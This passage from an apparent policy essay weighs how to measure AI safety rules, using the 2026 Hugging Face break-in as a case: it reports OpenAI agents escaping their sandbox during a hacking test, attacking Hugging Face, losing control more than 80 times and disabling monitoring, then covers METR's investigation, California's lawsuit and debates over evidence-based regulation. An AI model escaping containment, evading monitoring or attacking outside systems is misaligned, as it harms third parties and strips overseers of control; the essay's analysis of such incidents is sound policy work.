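The advantage is that testers can measure some of the steps, for example by attacking the safeguards before and after a rule takes effect and counting how often they fail. Other steps need expert forecasts, which have the weaknesses already described, and the errors multiply across steps. If each of the four numbers could be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 80 catastrophes per century.

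The estimate that the rule halves the risk is more reliable than the estimate of the risk itself, because errors in the other three steps cancel out when we compare the risk with and without the rule. But this holds only if the rule doesn't change those steps. If half of the newly blocked criminals went to a rival's model and got what they wanted, the risk would fall from 1% to only 0.75%, instead of 0.5%.

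### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented near miss so far, and it involved a disclosure law, an outside investigation and a lawsuit. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability.

California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox. Because nobody was hurt, the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

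OpenAI voluntarily published what it knew, and in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The disclosure was useful to the public, but it depended on the company's choice and on a victim that had already gone public. KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed containment failures of this kind. Other developers may have had none, not noticed them, or kept quiet about them.

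OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and invited METR to examine how the models had behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August, less than six weeks after Hugging Face's announcement.

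The terms of the investigation appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI chose the dates it covered. It did not cover earlier incidents, OpenAI's own inquiry or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repetition. METR accepted no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work, but METR stated that the report discloses any other removals important to its conclusions.

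METR's investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledged that this had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, and reported that OpenAI had twice invited them back after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. An auditor with a legal right of access would not need to worry about being invited back, though it might get less help from the developer's staff.

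On the day both reports came out, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed to matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in October and sued it on 16 November.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community. The state's case does not rest on SB 53. The state alleges in its complaint that the attack was entirely foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After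 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, in International Business Times UK, notes that these are self-reported incidents, not confirmed attacks on other organisations. The state seems to have learned about them through its dealings with OpenAI over the break-in rather than from reports under SB 53.

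Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000, though it might count differently. The larger threats to OpenAI are a court order to change how it tests its models and the loss of any profits the court traces to unlawful conduct. The penalties do not depend on the size of the disaster that might have happened, whereas Weil's punitive damages would be meant to reflect it.

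### What one case can establish

The episode shows that SB 53's definition of an incident has a large gap. One example is enough to show this, because the question is what the law required. The episode does not show whether SB 53 made developers more careful, because nobody knows how many times OpenAI would have lost control of its agents without the law. The number might have been 80, as it was with the law in force, or 160.

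METR's report shows that outsiders can investigate a serious incident within weeks and publish findings that embarrass a developer. OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards, but it would probably have done much the same without METR's investigation, because it had discovered a serious failure, angered another company and attracted the attention of every regulator in the field.

The effect of the threat of liability is even harder to judge. Public nuisance and unfair competition law both existed before July, and they did not prevent the break-in. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because a threat can prevent many incidents without preventing all of them, and OpenAI may not have expected the state to use those laws in this way. Other developers now know that the state might do so. The case does not yet show whether they will respond by improving containment or by keeping fewer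 written records.

The complaint cites OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that its agents had been able to disable monitoring and a later research paper on the difficulty of supervising more capable models, according to the Associated Press. A rival's lawyers might conclude that OpenAI would have been better off publishing less, so there is some reason to worry that such records will become scarcer. But concealment also carries legal risk if someone discovers it, since Bonta also alleges that the company's lack of transparency hides the true extent of the problem.

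### Whether to regulate before the evidence arrives

If nobody can measure a rule's effect on catastrophes, legislators have to decide whether to adopt it without that evidence. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that too high a standard of evidence prevents the rules that would produce the evidence.

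One argument is that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on how it had arisen. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many of them have worked for technology companies or taken their money. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Even if each launch had carried a 5% chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had a 63% chance of nine successes in a row.

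Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation, such as a ban on releasing a dangerous model, limits what developers may do with their systems. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, for instance by requiring them to register a model, document its risks or report incidents. They argue that a lack of evidence may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt reporting duties at once. They compare demands for more proof about AI to the tobacco industry's use of doubt as an excuse for delay in the 1960s.

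The tobacco comparison is limited. When the tobacco industry called for more evidence, smoking had already killed a great many people, and researchers could count them. Someone who asks for evidence about catastrophic AI harm may be stalling, or may be right that there is little.

A better argument against early regulation than denying the risk is that a government should first show that a problem exists, then define the outcome it wants and compare the alternatives. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, written before the current laws, makes this argument. It also warns that rules can create the failures they are meant to cure, as when licensing keeps new competitors out of a profession. In the model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari mentioned earlier, from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a badly placed standard makes the final product less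 safe.

The rarity of disasters strengthens this case. If a hundred years without a disaster can barely distinguish a good rule from a useless one, they can't show that a rule is useless either. Its supporters will point to the absence of disasters, the companies and officials who have adapted to it will defend it, and the public will keep paying for it. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and, if it works, halves a 1% annual risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If it works, it reduces expected losses by $5 billion a year, so it is worth having if the chance that it works is above 20%. A legislature that adopted ten such rules, each with a 10% chance of working, would expect to waste money on nine of them and might never be able to identify them.

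However, waiting also risks harm that may be irreversible, so acting is justified when a rule is inexpensive enough and likely enough to work. Critics and supporters of regulation disagree most about expensive measures such as compulsory approval. They disagree less about reporting duties than their language suggests. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure over technical requirements and for producing information that legislators can use later.

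Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a middle position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They would demand strong evidence only for policies that commit a government heavily. They also want researchers to work out how much risk AI adds beyond what people could already do without it, and to draw up a plan that matches possible future conditions with policy responses. For example, a government could agree in advance that a certain test result would trigger mandatory screening. Casper and colleagues find these goals too vague to act on and object that five of the 17 did not disclose ties to technology companies. Those ties are a reason to read the proposal carefully, but they do not make it a bad idea to agree on a plan in advance.

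After the veto, California's government commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". SB 53 broadly follows that approach. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting such laws into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the choice of when to act as an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may entrench policies that do not work and acting too late may leave society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to resolve this dilemma, because developers design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims.

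The Hugging Face break-in was a poor start for a law meant to generate evidence. Singer and colleagues accept that California must make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. The middle position is attractive only if the rules collect the information that would later justify tightening or repealing them.

### Rules that would produce data

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would help. Developers would register their most capable models, assess the risks, have an outsider assess them too, and keep records of their security, computing power and shutdown procedures. Officials would see the full documents, and the public would see an edited version. Courts could compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors, which would give companies a reason to keep records, something lawyers now often advise them not to do.

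Incident reports would be much more useful if they included failures that injured no one and stated how much testing or use had taken place. If a developer lost control of its agents 80 times in each of two years but ran twice as many tests in the second year, the rate per test would have halved.

Comparing developers' reports with those of victims and whistleblowers can also yield an estimate of the total number of incidents. Suppose developers report 40 incidents, victims and whistleblowers report 20, and ten appear on both lists. Developers reported half of the incidents on the second list, so they probably report about half of all incidents, which would put the total at around 80. Biologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous incidents.

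Officials could collect a year of data before a rule takes effect and introduce different rules on different dates. They could also choose at random whom to inspect, as California did with workplaces. But with five developers, there are only ten ways to pick two for inspection. Even if inspections had no effect, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the two inspected companies improved more than the other three.

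Each developer has many safety tests, so it would be better to select tests at random and check them a second time, as suggested earlier for auditors. This would give a fair estimate of how much a second check finds. It would not measure how much the threat of a check improves behaviour, because a developer that expects a check at any time should be more careful with every test, including those not selected.

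A legislature can write an end date into a rule, so that it lapses unless lawmakers renew it after reviewing measures they named when they passed it. California's SB 53 has a weaker version, under which the state's technology department must review the evidence every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the law's definitions, according to the Legislature's analysis. An end date partly answers the complaint that untested rules never go away, but it would also give a developer that dislikes the rule a reason to limit the evidence available before the vote.
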